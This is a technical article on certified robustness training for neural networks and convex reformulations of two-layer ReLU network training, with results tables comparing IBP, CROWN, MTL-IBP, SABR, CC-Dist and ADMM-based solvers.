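On convolutional networks trained for certification, the percentage of images certified by the cones ranged from 0.3 points below α,β-CROWN's to 2.7 points above it. These differences are small for tests of 200 or 300 images per network. α,β-CROWN also ran on an older graphics processor with 12 GB of memory, and it was limited to two minutes per property. It ran out of memory in two MNIST tests at a larger radius, where the cones certified about 8% and 7% of images.

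### Results by setting

The table collects results for which the papers report both accuracy and time. Sizes count inputs, hidden neurons and outputs.

| Method | Network | Perturbation | Certified | Survived attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank SDP | MNIST, 994 units | ℓ2, 1.0 | 53% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| SDP-CROWN | same | ℓ2, 1.0 | 32.5% | 54% | 2.5 seconds |
| SDP-CROWN | CIFAR-10, 65,546 units | ℓ2, 8/255 | 63.5% | 72.5% | 73 seconds |
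| Full SDP | MNIST, 1,294 units | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 86% | 90% | 329 minutes |
| Second-order cones | same | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 52% | 90% | 19 seconds |
| Linear, cones, then SDP | same | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 86% | 90% | 45 minutes |
| Second-order cones | CIFAR-10, 23,242 units | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 36.5% | 38% | about 5 minutes |

Only rows with the same network and perturbation can be compared directly. For images, an ℓ∞ ball is much larger than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. Training also differs: the two networks with ℓ2 results had limits on stretching, and the CIFAR-10 network in the last row was trained for certification, while the networks on which Dathathri and colleagues certified 88% and 40% were not trained with verification in mind.

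## Do tighter dual bounds train more robust networks?

The first certified defenses trained each network to minimize its own dual bound. Researchers have since found much tighter bounds, but for years looser ones seemed to train better networks. Networks trained with interval arithmetic, the loosest bound of all, often had the highest certified accuracy.

### The training problem

Let θ be the network's weights. For training example i, let Bᵢ(θ, λᵢ) be the vector of upper bounds on how far each rival's score can exceed the correct class's score, computed with multipliers λᵢ. Certified training solves

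**minimize over θ: Σᵢ L(Bᵢ(θ, λᵢ))**,

where L is the cross-entropy loss. As Wong and Kolter showed, each term is at least as large as the worst cross-entropy loss in the ball. A rule can fix the multipliers, such as Wong and Kolter's slope u/(u − l), or the optimizer can adjust them alongside the weights, as Raghunathan and colleagues did with the vector κ of the gradient SDP.

Each bound comes from a convex program, but the training problem is nonconvex because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. A network with one hidden neuron shows this at ε = 0, where every bound equals the network's actual loss. Suppose the input is 1 and the rival leads by w₂ReLU(w₁). The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give a lead of 0, but their midpoint (1, 1) gives a lead of 1. The loss increases with the lead, so it is higher at the midpoint than at either endpoint and isn't convex in the weights.

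### How intervals overtook the linear dual

In 2018, Wong et al. scaled the linear dual to larger networks by using random projections to estimate the terms that took the most computation. That year, Gowal et al. and Mirman et al. trained networks with **interval bound propagation (IBP)**, which bounds each layer's outputs separately with interval arithmetic. For a layer with weights W and biases b, if the inputs have midpoints m and radii r, the outputs before the ReLU have midpoints Wm + b and radii |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. IBP takes two matrix products per layer and gives the same bound as the dual of Dvijotham et al. with every multiplier set to zero.

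IBP training was unstable at first. Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε slowly over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the clean loss to the interval loss (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule with better initial weights, a new regularizer and batch normalization, which rescales the activations.

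In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five bounds at ε = 0.3. They scored each bound's tightness on a normally trained network by plotting the share of images it certified at each ε and measuring the area under the curve. Two of the bounds are hybrids. hBox treats affine layers exactly but replaces each unstable ReLU's output with an interval. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a CROWN backward pass for the output.

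| Bound used for training and certification | Tightness score | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's dual | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first in five and lost the sixth to CROWN-IBP by 0.7 points.

This result is called a paradox because a perfect optimizer could not produce it. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so hBox would certify at least as many images as IBP even with the weights that are best for IBP. Training with hBox must have failed to find weights that good.

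### Jumps and curvature in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds. The first is discontinuity. In one of their examples, the goal is to keep ReLU(x + w) + 1 large, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum over x is 1. When w is negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 and also gives 1. When w becomes slightly positive, CROWN switches to a line of slope 1 and its lower bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient then points towards larger w, away from the negative values where the bound is 1.

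Wong and Kolter's slope gives (1 + w²)/2 in this example, which has no jump but dips to ½ at w = 0. IBP gives the exact value 1 throughout.

Jovanović and colleagues call the second property sensitivity. If the first layer's weights shift by δ, the IBP bound changes piecewise linearly. Wong and Kolter's bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, because it multiplies slopes of the form u/(u − l) through the layers. By Jovanović and colleagues' formula, the degree of these polynomials can reach 18 million for a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. That is a worst-case limit, but such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

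To test the effect of jumps, they loosened IBP by widening the interval before every ReLU in an MNIST network by 1.5 on each side. Training still reached a certified accuracy of 77.3%. They then replaced the constant with a sawtooth that varied between 0 and 1.5 as the interval's ends moved, so the intervals were never looser than before. Certified accuracy was 79.6% with few jumps, but fell to 11.3%, no better than guessing, with a thousand jumps per unit of movement. Jumps may not be the only cause, since a sawtooth this fine also multiplies the gradient at each interval end by about 1,500.

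Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter bounds by modifying the relaxations in many ways, but removing a jump often made the bound looser or more sensitive, and no modification beat IBP. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much each property contributes.

### Looseness as regularization

IBP may also do well because it changes the network. Without its ReLUs, the two-neuron example computes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which ranges from −2ε to 2ε. IBP adds the neurons' ranges and gives −4ε to 4ε. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width the propagation tightness, which is ½ here and 1 when IBP is exact.

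For two linear layers, exactness requires all paths from a given input to a given output to have weight products of the same sign. So if the two layers together map ten inputs to ten outputs and no entry is zero, at most 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. Random weights are far from meeting this condition, with a propagation tightness of about 0.056 when the hidden layer has 500 neurons. IBP training on CIFAR-10 raised the tightness to as much as 0.98 for large ε, while training on gradient attacks barely changed it.

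This regularization lowers clean accuracy, and whether it is worthwhile depends on ε. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, Mao and colleagues compared IBP with COLT, which runs attacks inside a convex relaxation and uses no interval bounds. The COLT figures come from earlier work.

| Method | ε | Propagation tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
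| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP's restrictions on the weights do more harm than good at the smaller ε, but at the larger ε they make enough additional images certifiable to give IBP the higher certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues also found that widening a network helps IBP training more reliably than deepening it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers.

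### Where tighter bounds helped

If jumps and local optima are the problem, smoothing the loss should make training with tighter bounds work better. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens sharp local minima. They certify every network with the same strong verifier, so differences in final accuracy come from training.

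Their first method estimates the smoothed gradient from loss values alone. With this method, CROWN beat IBP on a small network in all four combinations of dataset and ε, partly because smoothing made IBP worse. Against IBP with ordinary gradients, smoothed CROWN won only at the smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, it won by 38.95% to 37.69% at 2/255 but lost by 22.19% to 25.72% at 8/255.

The second method averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights, so it can train larger networks. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, it brought CROWN's certified accuracy to 54.91%, compared with 45.36% for IBP. CROWN reached 53.16% with standard training, without smoothing, so most of that gain did not depend on smoothing. The paradox therefore does not always hold, even for standard training. Balauca and colleagues could not test the seven-layer network that most recent work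 uses, because CROWN requires too much computation on it.

Optimized slopes can help too. On a still smaller MNIST network, training with one step of α-CROWN's slope optimization certified 85.15% of images, compared with 85.00% for smoothed CROWN and 82.46% for IBP. The 0.15-point gain over smoothed CROWN is too small to show that optimizing the slopes was worthwhile.

Poor tuning also explains part of the paradox. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the training settings of a seven-layer network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified and 76.33% clean accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 69.18% for IBP. CROWN-IBP did best when it kept some weight on the CROWN bound until the end of training. At 8/255, that weight had to fall almost to zero, and the two methods performed about equally.

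### Mixing attacks with intervals

Most leading methods now combine an attack, which underestimates the worst loss, with IBP, which overestimates it. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, minimizes

**(1 − τ) · (loss at the attacked input) + τ · (loss computed from IBP bounds)**,

with τ between 0 and 1. Setting τ = 0 gives ordinary training on attacks, and τ = 1 gives IBP training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses τ = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and τ = 0.5 at 8/255, so the interval term matters far more at the larger radius. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the score differences before computing the loss. In the two-neuron example, an attack that finds the true maximum of 2ε and an interval bound of 4ε would give a mixed score of 2(1 + τ)ε.

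SABR, another method of this kind, runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the point it finds, instead of to the whole ball. When Mao and colleagues shrank this box in their study of propagation tightness, both clean and certified accuracy rose until its radius fell to about 0.4ε.

None of these mixed losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. A verifier that splits neurons supplies the proof after training. Using different methods for training and certification suits the two tasks. Training on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes requires about eight million bounds, each with a gradient that the optimizer can follow. Certification needs no gradient with respect to the weights, and De Palma allows up to ten minutes per test image.

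The full verifier certifies many more images than bounds without neuron splitting when ε is small. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, bounds without neuron splitting certified 51.35% of images, while the full verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

But a strong verifier can't replace the interval term. When De Palma trained a network only on attacks at 2/255, the verifier certified just 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The search doesn't finish in time when too many neurons are unstable. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) sampled inputs around MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and found about a third as many unstable neurons in an IBP-trained network as in one trained on attacks.

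### What careful comparisons show

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods on one seven-layer architecture, with a shared implementation and systematic tuning, and evaluated them with the same verifier. Earlier papers had usually copied the published results of competing methods, although training schedules and verification times differed. Retraining improved almost every method's certified accuracy, and much of the newer methods' advantage at large ε disappeared. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's certified error had appeared to be about 8% larger than that of the best newer method. After retuning, it was about 2.5% larger.

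They also found that different methods fail on the same images. At ε = 0.3, none of six certified MNIST networks could be proved safe on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks failed independently, we would expect about zero such images.

Kaulen and colleagues object that a single pair of accuracies can't rank methods that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. They tried 300 settings per method and benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. At small ε, SABR gave the best results when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP each gave some of the best trade-offs.

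De Palma's method, CC-Dist, addresses the loss of clean accuracy differently. It first trains a teacher network on attacks, then trains a second network with the CC-IBP loss and a penalty that keeps its last hidden activations, including a range around them computed from IBP, close to the teacher's. The teacher can hardly be certified, but the second network inherits some of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not change significantly.

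The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, except in the last row, where the second number is the share of images still classified correctly under a strong set of attacks. That row is for the best attack-trained network in these studies with the same seven-layer architecture. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Method | Study | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
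|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99% | 48.51 / 35.28% | 26.77 / 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 35.97 / 27.73% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99% | 50.98 / 35.35% | 32.12 / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 / 60.94% | 52.47 / 34.41% | 30.82 / 22.20% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44% | 56.06 / 34.26% | 42.10 / 27.42% |
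| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54% | 54.18 / 35.27% | 39.75 / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43% | 55.18 / 35.05% | 43.86 / 27.61% |
| Training on attacks | De Palma; Mao and colleagues for 8/255 | 88.23 / 73.26% | 78.95 / 42.48% | 47.18 / 34.17% |

Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant, so the top certified accuracies at 2/255 are effectively tied. They did not include CC-Dist in their search. Another of their SABR settings reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, which suggests that careful tuning can produce much of the same improvement as the teacher.

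All these certified results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the studies chose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the trade-offs were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

With other architectures, training against attacks can achieve better results than those in the last row. On TinyImageNet, one of De Palma's residual networks classified 39.98% of images correctly under a 40-step attack, compared with 36.07% for the seven-layer teacher. Larger datasets remain difficult for certified training. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, CC-Dist averaged 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy.

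Better verifiers alone could not close the gap to attack-trained networks. In the *CTBENCH* results at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network classified 67.69% of images correctly under attack and had a certified accuracy of 64.41%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points. At 8/255 it could add at most 0.6. Any larger improvement has to come from training or from a different kind of network. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy that De Palma lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its architecture prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to an input coordinate, so a margin above 2ε certifies a prediction without relaxing individual neurons.

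## How can training a two-layer ReLU network be a convex program?

The training problems of the previous section are nonconvex in the weights. For networks with one hidden layer, duality can remove this kind of nonconvexity when it is applied to the weights with the data held fixed. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, derive a convex program with the same optimal value as training without an adversary, and a formula that converts its solution into network weights.

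### From weight decay to a constraint on every neuron

In this section, the rows of the matrix X are the n training inputs and y holds their targets. Neuron j has hidden weights uⱼ and output weight αⱼ, so the network's predictions on the training data are Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(Xuⱼ). Adding a constant 1 to every input takes care of biases. Training with squared loss and weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, solves

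minimize ½‖Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(Xuⱼ) − y‖₂² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖₂² + αⱼ²), with β > 0.

The derivation starts by rescaling the weights. Multiplying uⱼ by a positive number and dividing αⱼ by the same number doesn't change the predictions. Among these rescalings, the penalty on neuron j is smallest when ‖uⱼ‖₂ = |αⱼ|, and it then equals β‖uⱼ‖₂|αⱼ|. We can therefore restrict every uⱼ to the unit ball and replace the penalty with β Σⱼ |αⱼ| without changing the optimal value.

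For fixed hidden weights, this is a convex problem in the output weights. Its dual is

maximize λᵀy − ½‖λ‖₂² subject to |λᵀReLU(Xuⱼ)| ≤ β for every neuron j,

with one multiplier λᵢ per training point. The best λ is the vector of residuals, the targets minus the predictions. The constraint limits how strongly any neuron's output can line up with what the network still gets wrong.

The hidden weights aren't fixed, though. To get a bound that holds for every choice of them, Pilanci and Ergen impose the constraint on all possible neurons:

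**maximize λᵀy − ½‖λ‖₂² subject to |λᵀReLU(Xu)| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1.**

Training is a minimization, so by weak duality any feasible λ gives a lower bound on the training objective. The constraint on λ is a worst-case constraint like those in robust optimization, with λ as the decision and the unit ball of possible neurons as the uncertainty set.

### One linear problem per activation pattern

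The function λᵀReLU(Xu) isn't concave in u, so the linear theory doesn't apply to it directly. But it is linear on any region of u where the neuron stays either on or off at each training input. Each training input xᵢ defines a hyperplane xᵢᵀu = 0 in the space of hidden weights, and neurons on one side of it are on at xᵢ. Together the n hyperplanes cut the space into cone-shaped cells, and all the neurons in a cell have the same **activation pattern**, the set of training inputs at which they are on.

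Write pattern k as a diagonal matrix Dₖ with a 1 for each training point where the neuron is on and a 0 elsewhere. In its cell, ReLU(Xu) = DₖXu. The matrix Sₖ = (2Dₖ − I)X is X with the signs of the "off" rows reversed, so the cell contains exactly the u with Sₖu ≥ 0. The constraint over all neurons now splits into finitely many, two for each pattern:

max { ±λᵀDₖXu : ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, Sₖu ≥ 0 } ≤ β.

Each of these maximizes a linear function over a convex set, so duality can replace the maximum as it did for a robust linear constraint. The condition becomes

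there is s ≥ 0 with ‖±XᵀDₖλ + Sₖᵀs‖₂ ≤ β.

Strong duality holds because u = 0 lies inside the ball and satisfies the linear inequalities. The dual training problem is now a finite second-order cone program in λ and the vectors s.

Taking the dual once more leads back to a problem about weights. Give the plus version of constraint k a vector of multipliers vₖ and the minus version a vector wₖ. Maximizing over s ≥ 0 gives a finite value only if Sₖvₖ ≥ 0 and Sₖwₖ ≥ 0, and maximizing over λ produces a squared loss. The result is

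**minimize ½‖Σₖ DₖX(vₖ − wₖ) − y‖₂² + β Σₖ (‖vₖ‖₂ + ‖wₖ‖₂)**

**subject to Sₖvₖ ≥ 0 and Sₖwₖ ≥ 0 for every pattern k.**

The point λ = 0, s = 0 strictly satisfies every norm constraint, so strong duality holds here too. The objective is a group lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the norm of each block of coefficients and tends to set whole blocks to zero. The derivation extends to any convex loss.

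### Back to a network

The vector vₖ stands for the neurons with pattern k and positive output weight, and wₖ for those with negative output weight. Each nonzero block becomes one neuron:

- vₖ gives hidden weights vₖ/√‖vₖ‖₂ and output weight √‖vₖ‖₂;
- wₖ gives hidden weights wₖ/√‖wₖ‖₂ and output weight −√‖wₖ‖₂.

This network makes the same predictions as the convex program and has the same penalty. Conversely, we can turn any network into a feasible point of the convex program by adding up the vectors |αⱼ|uⱼ of all neurons that share a pattern and a sign of output weight. Each sum stays in the same cell because the cell is a convex cone, and by the triangle inequality its length is at most the sum of the separate lengths. So no network of any width can have a lower training objective than the convex program's minimum.

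The two problems have the same optimal value if the network has at least m* neurons, where m* is the smallest number of nonzero blocks in any solution. Pilanci and Ergen show that m* is at most n + 1. For a narrower network, the convex program still gives a lower bound, but the network may not be able to reach it.

### Two inputs by hand

Suppose the only training inputs are the numbers 1 and −1, with targets 1 and 0, and there is no bias. A neuron with positive hidden weight is on at 1 only, and a neuron with negative hidden weight is on at −1 only. (A weight of exactly 0 formally counts as a third pattern, but its constraints force v = w = 0.) With v₁, w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂, w₂ ≤ 0, the convex program is

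minimize ½(v₁ − w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − v₂)² + β(|v₁| + |w₁| + |v₂| + |w₂|).

For β < 1, the solution is v₁ = 1 − β, with the other variables at zero. The prediction at the first input is then 1 − β, which is below its target because of the penalty. Mapping this solution back to the network gives a single neuron whose hidden and output weights are both √(1 − β).

The dual confirms this. Its constraints reduce to |λ₁| ≤ β and |λ₂| ≤ β, and λ = (β, 0) gives β − β²/2, the same value as the solution above.

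Gradient descent on the original problem can miss this solution. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and a network with one neuron starts at hidden weight −1 and output weight 1. The neuron is off at the first input, so the gradient doesn't depend on that target. With small steps, both weights shrink towards zero and the hidden weight never becomes positive. The objective approaches 0.5, while the optimum is 0.095. The convex program has a variable for each pattern from the start, so it doesn't depend on a starting point.

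If both targets are 1, the solution has value 0.19 and two nonzero blocks, so the width condition requires two neurons. A single neuron can be active at only one of the inputs, and the lowest value achievable with one neuron is 0.595.

### Counting the patterns

The number of patterns, P, is the number of cells that n hyperplanes through the origin create. If r is the rank of X, the number of independent directions in the data, then

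P ≤ 2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Equality holds when the points are in general position. So 100 points have at most 200 patterns if r = 2, 9,902 if r = 3, and about 3.8 trillion if r = 10.

With d input features, the convex program has 2dP variables and 2nP linear inequalities. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard interior-point solver by a constant times d³r³(n/r)³ʳ. For a fixed rank r, this bound is polynomial in the number of points n, but the exponent grows with r. Doubling the number of points multiplies the bound by 64 for r = 2 and by about a billion for r = 10. The earlier exact method searched all combinations of patterns across the neurons, so its running time also grew exponentially with the network's width. Pilanci and Ergen note that the exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable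 unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal.

### Sampling patterns

For realistic data, one has to leave out most patterns. Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random vectors g, recording which entries of Xg are nonnegative, and solving the program with only the resulting patterns. Leaving out a pattern means fixing its vₖ and wₖ at zero, so the result is still a real network, and its objective is an upper bound on the optimum.

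A guarantee for this method comes from Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*. Suppose the number of sampled patterns is at least the smaller of

(n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 and (2/ξ)(n + 1 − ln ψ),

for chosen ψ and ξ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the optimal loss is at most ψ. The required number grows linearly with n and doesn't depend on the rank.

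The theorem concerns only the next pattern. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly bound the gap between the sampled program and the exact one. They argue that applying it repeatedly can cover many more patterns, but the probabilities of error then add up. A pattern that random sampling rarely finds could still lower the loss a great deal.

They tested the method on 40 random points in two dimensions, with 15 runs for each number of patterns. Once they sampled 128 patterns, the loss was low and nearly the same in every run, and more patterns barely reduced it. By the sum above, 40 points of rank 2 have at most 80 patterns, so the sample may have included all of them. The test is therefore little evidence of what happens when most patterns are missing. The upper bound of 11,239 patterns that they compare with 128 comes from a looser formula. The theorem also gives only a weak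 guarantee for 128 patterns, which correspond to ψξ = 0.318. With ψ = ξ = 0.56, for example, one could be only 44% confident that the chance of an improvement is at most 56%.

*Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a stronger kind of guarantee, a bound on the gap between the relaxation and the original nonconvex problem. For random training data, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches an objective value within a logarithmic factor of the optimum.

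For a particular dataset, the lower bound from a feasible λ limits how far a trained network's objective value can be above the optimum. Showing that λ is feasible is difficult because it requires proving that |Σᵢ λᵢ ReLU(xᵢᵀu)| is at most β over the unit ball. The sum is a ReLU network with input u and one neuron per training point, so finding its largest absolute value is the same kind of maximization as certification. If a relaxation gives an upper bound B > β, scaling λ by β/B makes it feasible.

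### Faster solvers

Even with few patterns, an interior-point solver is slow because every step solves a new linear system, at a cost that grows with the cube of the number of variables. Bai and colleagues instead use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps separate copies of the variables for the loss, the penalty and the constraints. Each iteration does four things:

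- it fits the data while staying close to the other copies, which for squared loss means solving a linear system;
- it shortens every block by a fixed amount, and sets blocks shorter than that to zero;
- it replaces negative constraint values with zero;
- it adjusts multipliers that push the copies towards agreement.

The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the method factors it once, and each later iteration takes time quadratic in the number of variables. Bai and colleagues prove that the method converges to the global optimum of the program it solves, whether exact or sampled, if the loss is smooth and strictly convex and the step size is small enough.

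*Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) instead drops the cone constraints and first solves the resulting unconstrained problem, which corresponds to a "gated" network whose neurons have fixed patterns. The second step splits each block of the solution into a valid vₖ and wₖ. This is possible if the cell has an interior, because any vector is then the difference of two vectors in the cell. The split keeps the predictions on the training data the same but may increase the penalty. In tests on more than 70 datasets, these convex methods were faster and more reliable than the standard optimizers Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent).

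### Lower training loss, worse predictions

Bai and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 8 in MNIST, using all 11,809 training images at full size. They sampled 24 patterns, which give at most 48 neurons. They compared ordinary backpropagation, a few iterations of ADMM, and an interior-point solver that finds the sampled program's global optimum to high precision. The table shows averages over five runs.

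| Loss | Method | Training objective | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared | backpropagation | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 seconds |
| squared | ADMM, 10 iterations | 223.2 | 98.90% | 13 minutes |
| squared | interior-point solver | 1.146 | 70.99% | 4.1 hours |
| cross-entropy | backpropagation | 437.6 | 98.91% | 62 seconds |
| cross-entropy | ADMM, 34 iterations | 310.3 | 98.89% | 9 minutes |
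| cross-entropy | interior-point solver | 1.007 | 98.21% | 3.9 hours |

With squared loss, the interior-point solver reached an objective more than 350 times lower than backpropagation's, but its network misclassified 29% of the test images. Bai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With 24 patterns and 784 pixels, the differences vₖ − wₖ have 18,816 entries, which is more than the number of training images and enough to fit the training labels almost exactly. Stopping ADMM after ten iterations on the same program kept it far from the optimum and gave slightly better accuracy than backpropagation.

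A global optimum guarantees the lowest training objective, but not good predictions on new data. A very low objective doesn't always ruin predictions, since with cross-entropy the same solver came equally close to zero and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy. How well the optimum generalizes depends on the loss, the penalty and the patterns, and a larger β might have helped in the squared-loss case. None of these results is for the exact program, and 24 patterns are far too few for the sampling theorem, which requires at least n.

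Pilanci and Ergen's experiments are smaller, and their results are also mixed. On 106 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, SGD reached an objective of 0.0042 and a test accuracy of 62.75%. A convex program using the patterns of the untrained network lowered the objective to 0.0032, but accuracy fell to 60.15%. Using the patterns of the SGD-trained network plus some random ones lowered the objective to 0.0022 and raised accuracy to 66.80%, but this version requires training the network with SGD first.

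On five points on a line, they found that SGD often got stuck with 8 neurons and succeeded more often with 15 or 50. This fits a result that Bai and colleagues cite. With at least 2n + 2 neurons, the training loss has no "spurious valleys", regions where every path to a global optimum must first go uphill. The convex program's advantage over SGD in training loss is therefore probably largest for narrow networks that still meet the width condition.

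ADMM can also compete with backpropagation on speed when images are small. On Fashion-MNIST images of pullovers and bags, reduced to 196 pixels, ADMM took 11 seconds and reached 98.45% accuracy, while backpropagation took 25 seconds and reached 98.12%. On the full-size images, ADMM was more than five times slower.

### Deeper networks

The derivation relies on the network being a sum of independent neurons, which a deeper network generally isn't. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (2021) proves that standard deep networks can have a duality gap even when their activations are linear. The gap disappears if the model is a sum of enough separate deep networks and is trained with a suitable penalty.

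In *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021), each of these sub-networks has two hidden layers. The convex program needs a variable for each combination of patterns across both layers, and for each choice of signs for the weights between the layers. The network needs at most n + 1 sub-networks, which is similar to the width condition for single neurons.

The computation needed rises steeply with depth. *Path Regularization* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) replaces weight decay with a penalty on the products of weights along each path from input to output. For sub-networks with m₁ neurons in the first hidden layer, its bound on the computation grows with n to the power 3(m₁ + 1)r, compared with 3r for two-layer networks. If r = 2 and m₁ = 10, the exponent is 66 instead of 6. Adding a third hidden layer, with ten neurons in the second, raises it to 666.

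They reduce the exponent by replacing X with an approximation of lower rank k. For sub-networks with two hidden layers of widths m₁ and m₂, this raises the optimal objective by at most a factor of

(1 + √(m₁m₂) · Rσ/β)²,

where σ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards and R limits how quickly the loss can change with the predictions. With m₁ = m₂ = 10 and Rσ = 0.01β, the objective is at most 21% above the optimum. With Rσ = β, the factor is 121 and the guarantee is useless.

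Convolutional networks keep the rank low without approximation because each filter receives only a small patch of the image. A 3 × 3 filter on a one-channel image has nine weights, so r is at most 9 for any image size, although each patch then counts as a data point. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) derives convex programs for two- and three-layer convolutional networks.

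Two papers avoid listing patterns by using completely positive matrices, which also gave an exact but intractable program for verification. Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), in *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, treat deep networks with linear activations. Their program's size depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, not on the depth or the number of training points. But a singular value decomposition already solves this training problem, so they describe their result's value as mainly structural. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization*, cover networks of any depth whose weights come from a finite list. They state that the cone still contains the combinatorial difficulty. They used special-purpose optical hardware to train a network with about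 1.1 bits per weight to 94.95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. They round the solver's output to obtain valid weights, so this accuracy doesn't show that the network is globally optimal.

### Recovering sparse weights and training small heads

The convex form can also be used in proofs. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, suppose that a two-layer network with few nonzero hidden weights generated the targets, and ask whether an algorithm can find those weights. With the patterns fixed, the predictions are linear in the products of hidden and output weights, so methods for recovering sparse signals apply. Their algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step and keeps only the largest entries. For random Gaussian inputs, they prove that it recovers the weights with high probability if each neuron is on for a fixed share of the training points and any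 two patterns differ on a fixed share.

Sparsity also reduces the number of patterns. With 100 points in ten dimensions, a neuron with at most two nonzero weights has 45 possible pairs of inputs and at most 200 patterns for each pair. That makes at most 9,000 patterns, compared with 3.8 trillion for unrestricted neurons.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) uses the largest models in this line of work. Its method, COALA, trains a two-layer network on top of a language model to predict which of two answers people prefer. COALA solves a program with sampled patterns by ADMM, then freezes the hidden layer and adjusts the output weights with a convex logistic regression. Feng and Pilanci tested it with six language models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on a single graphics processor. COALA used as little as 17.6%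 of the computation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that adjusts the language model's own weights.

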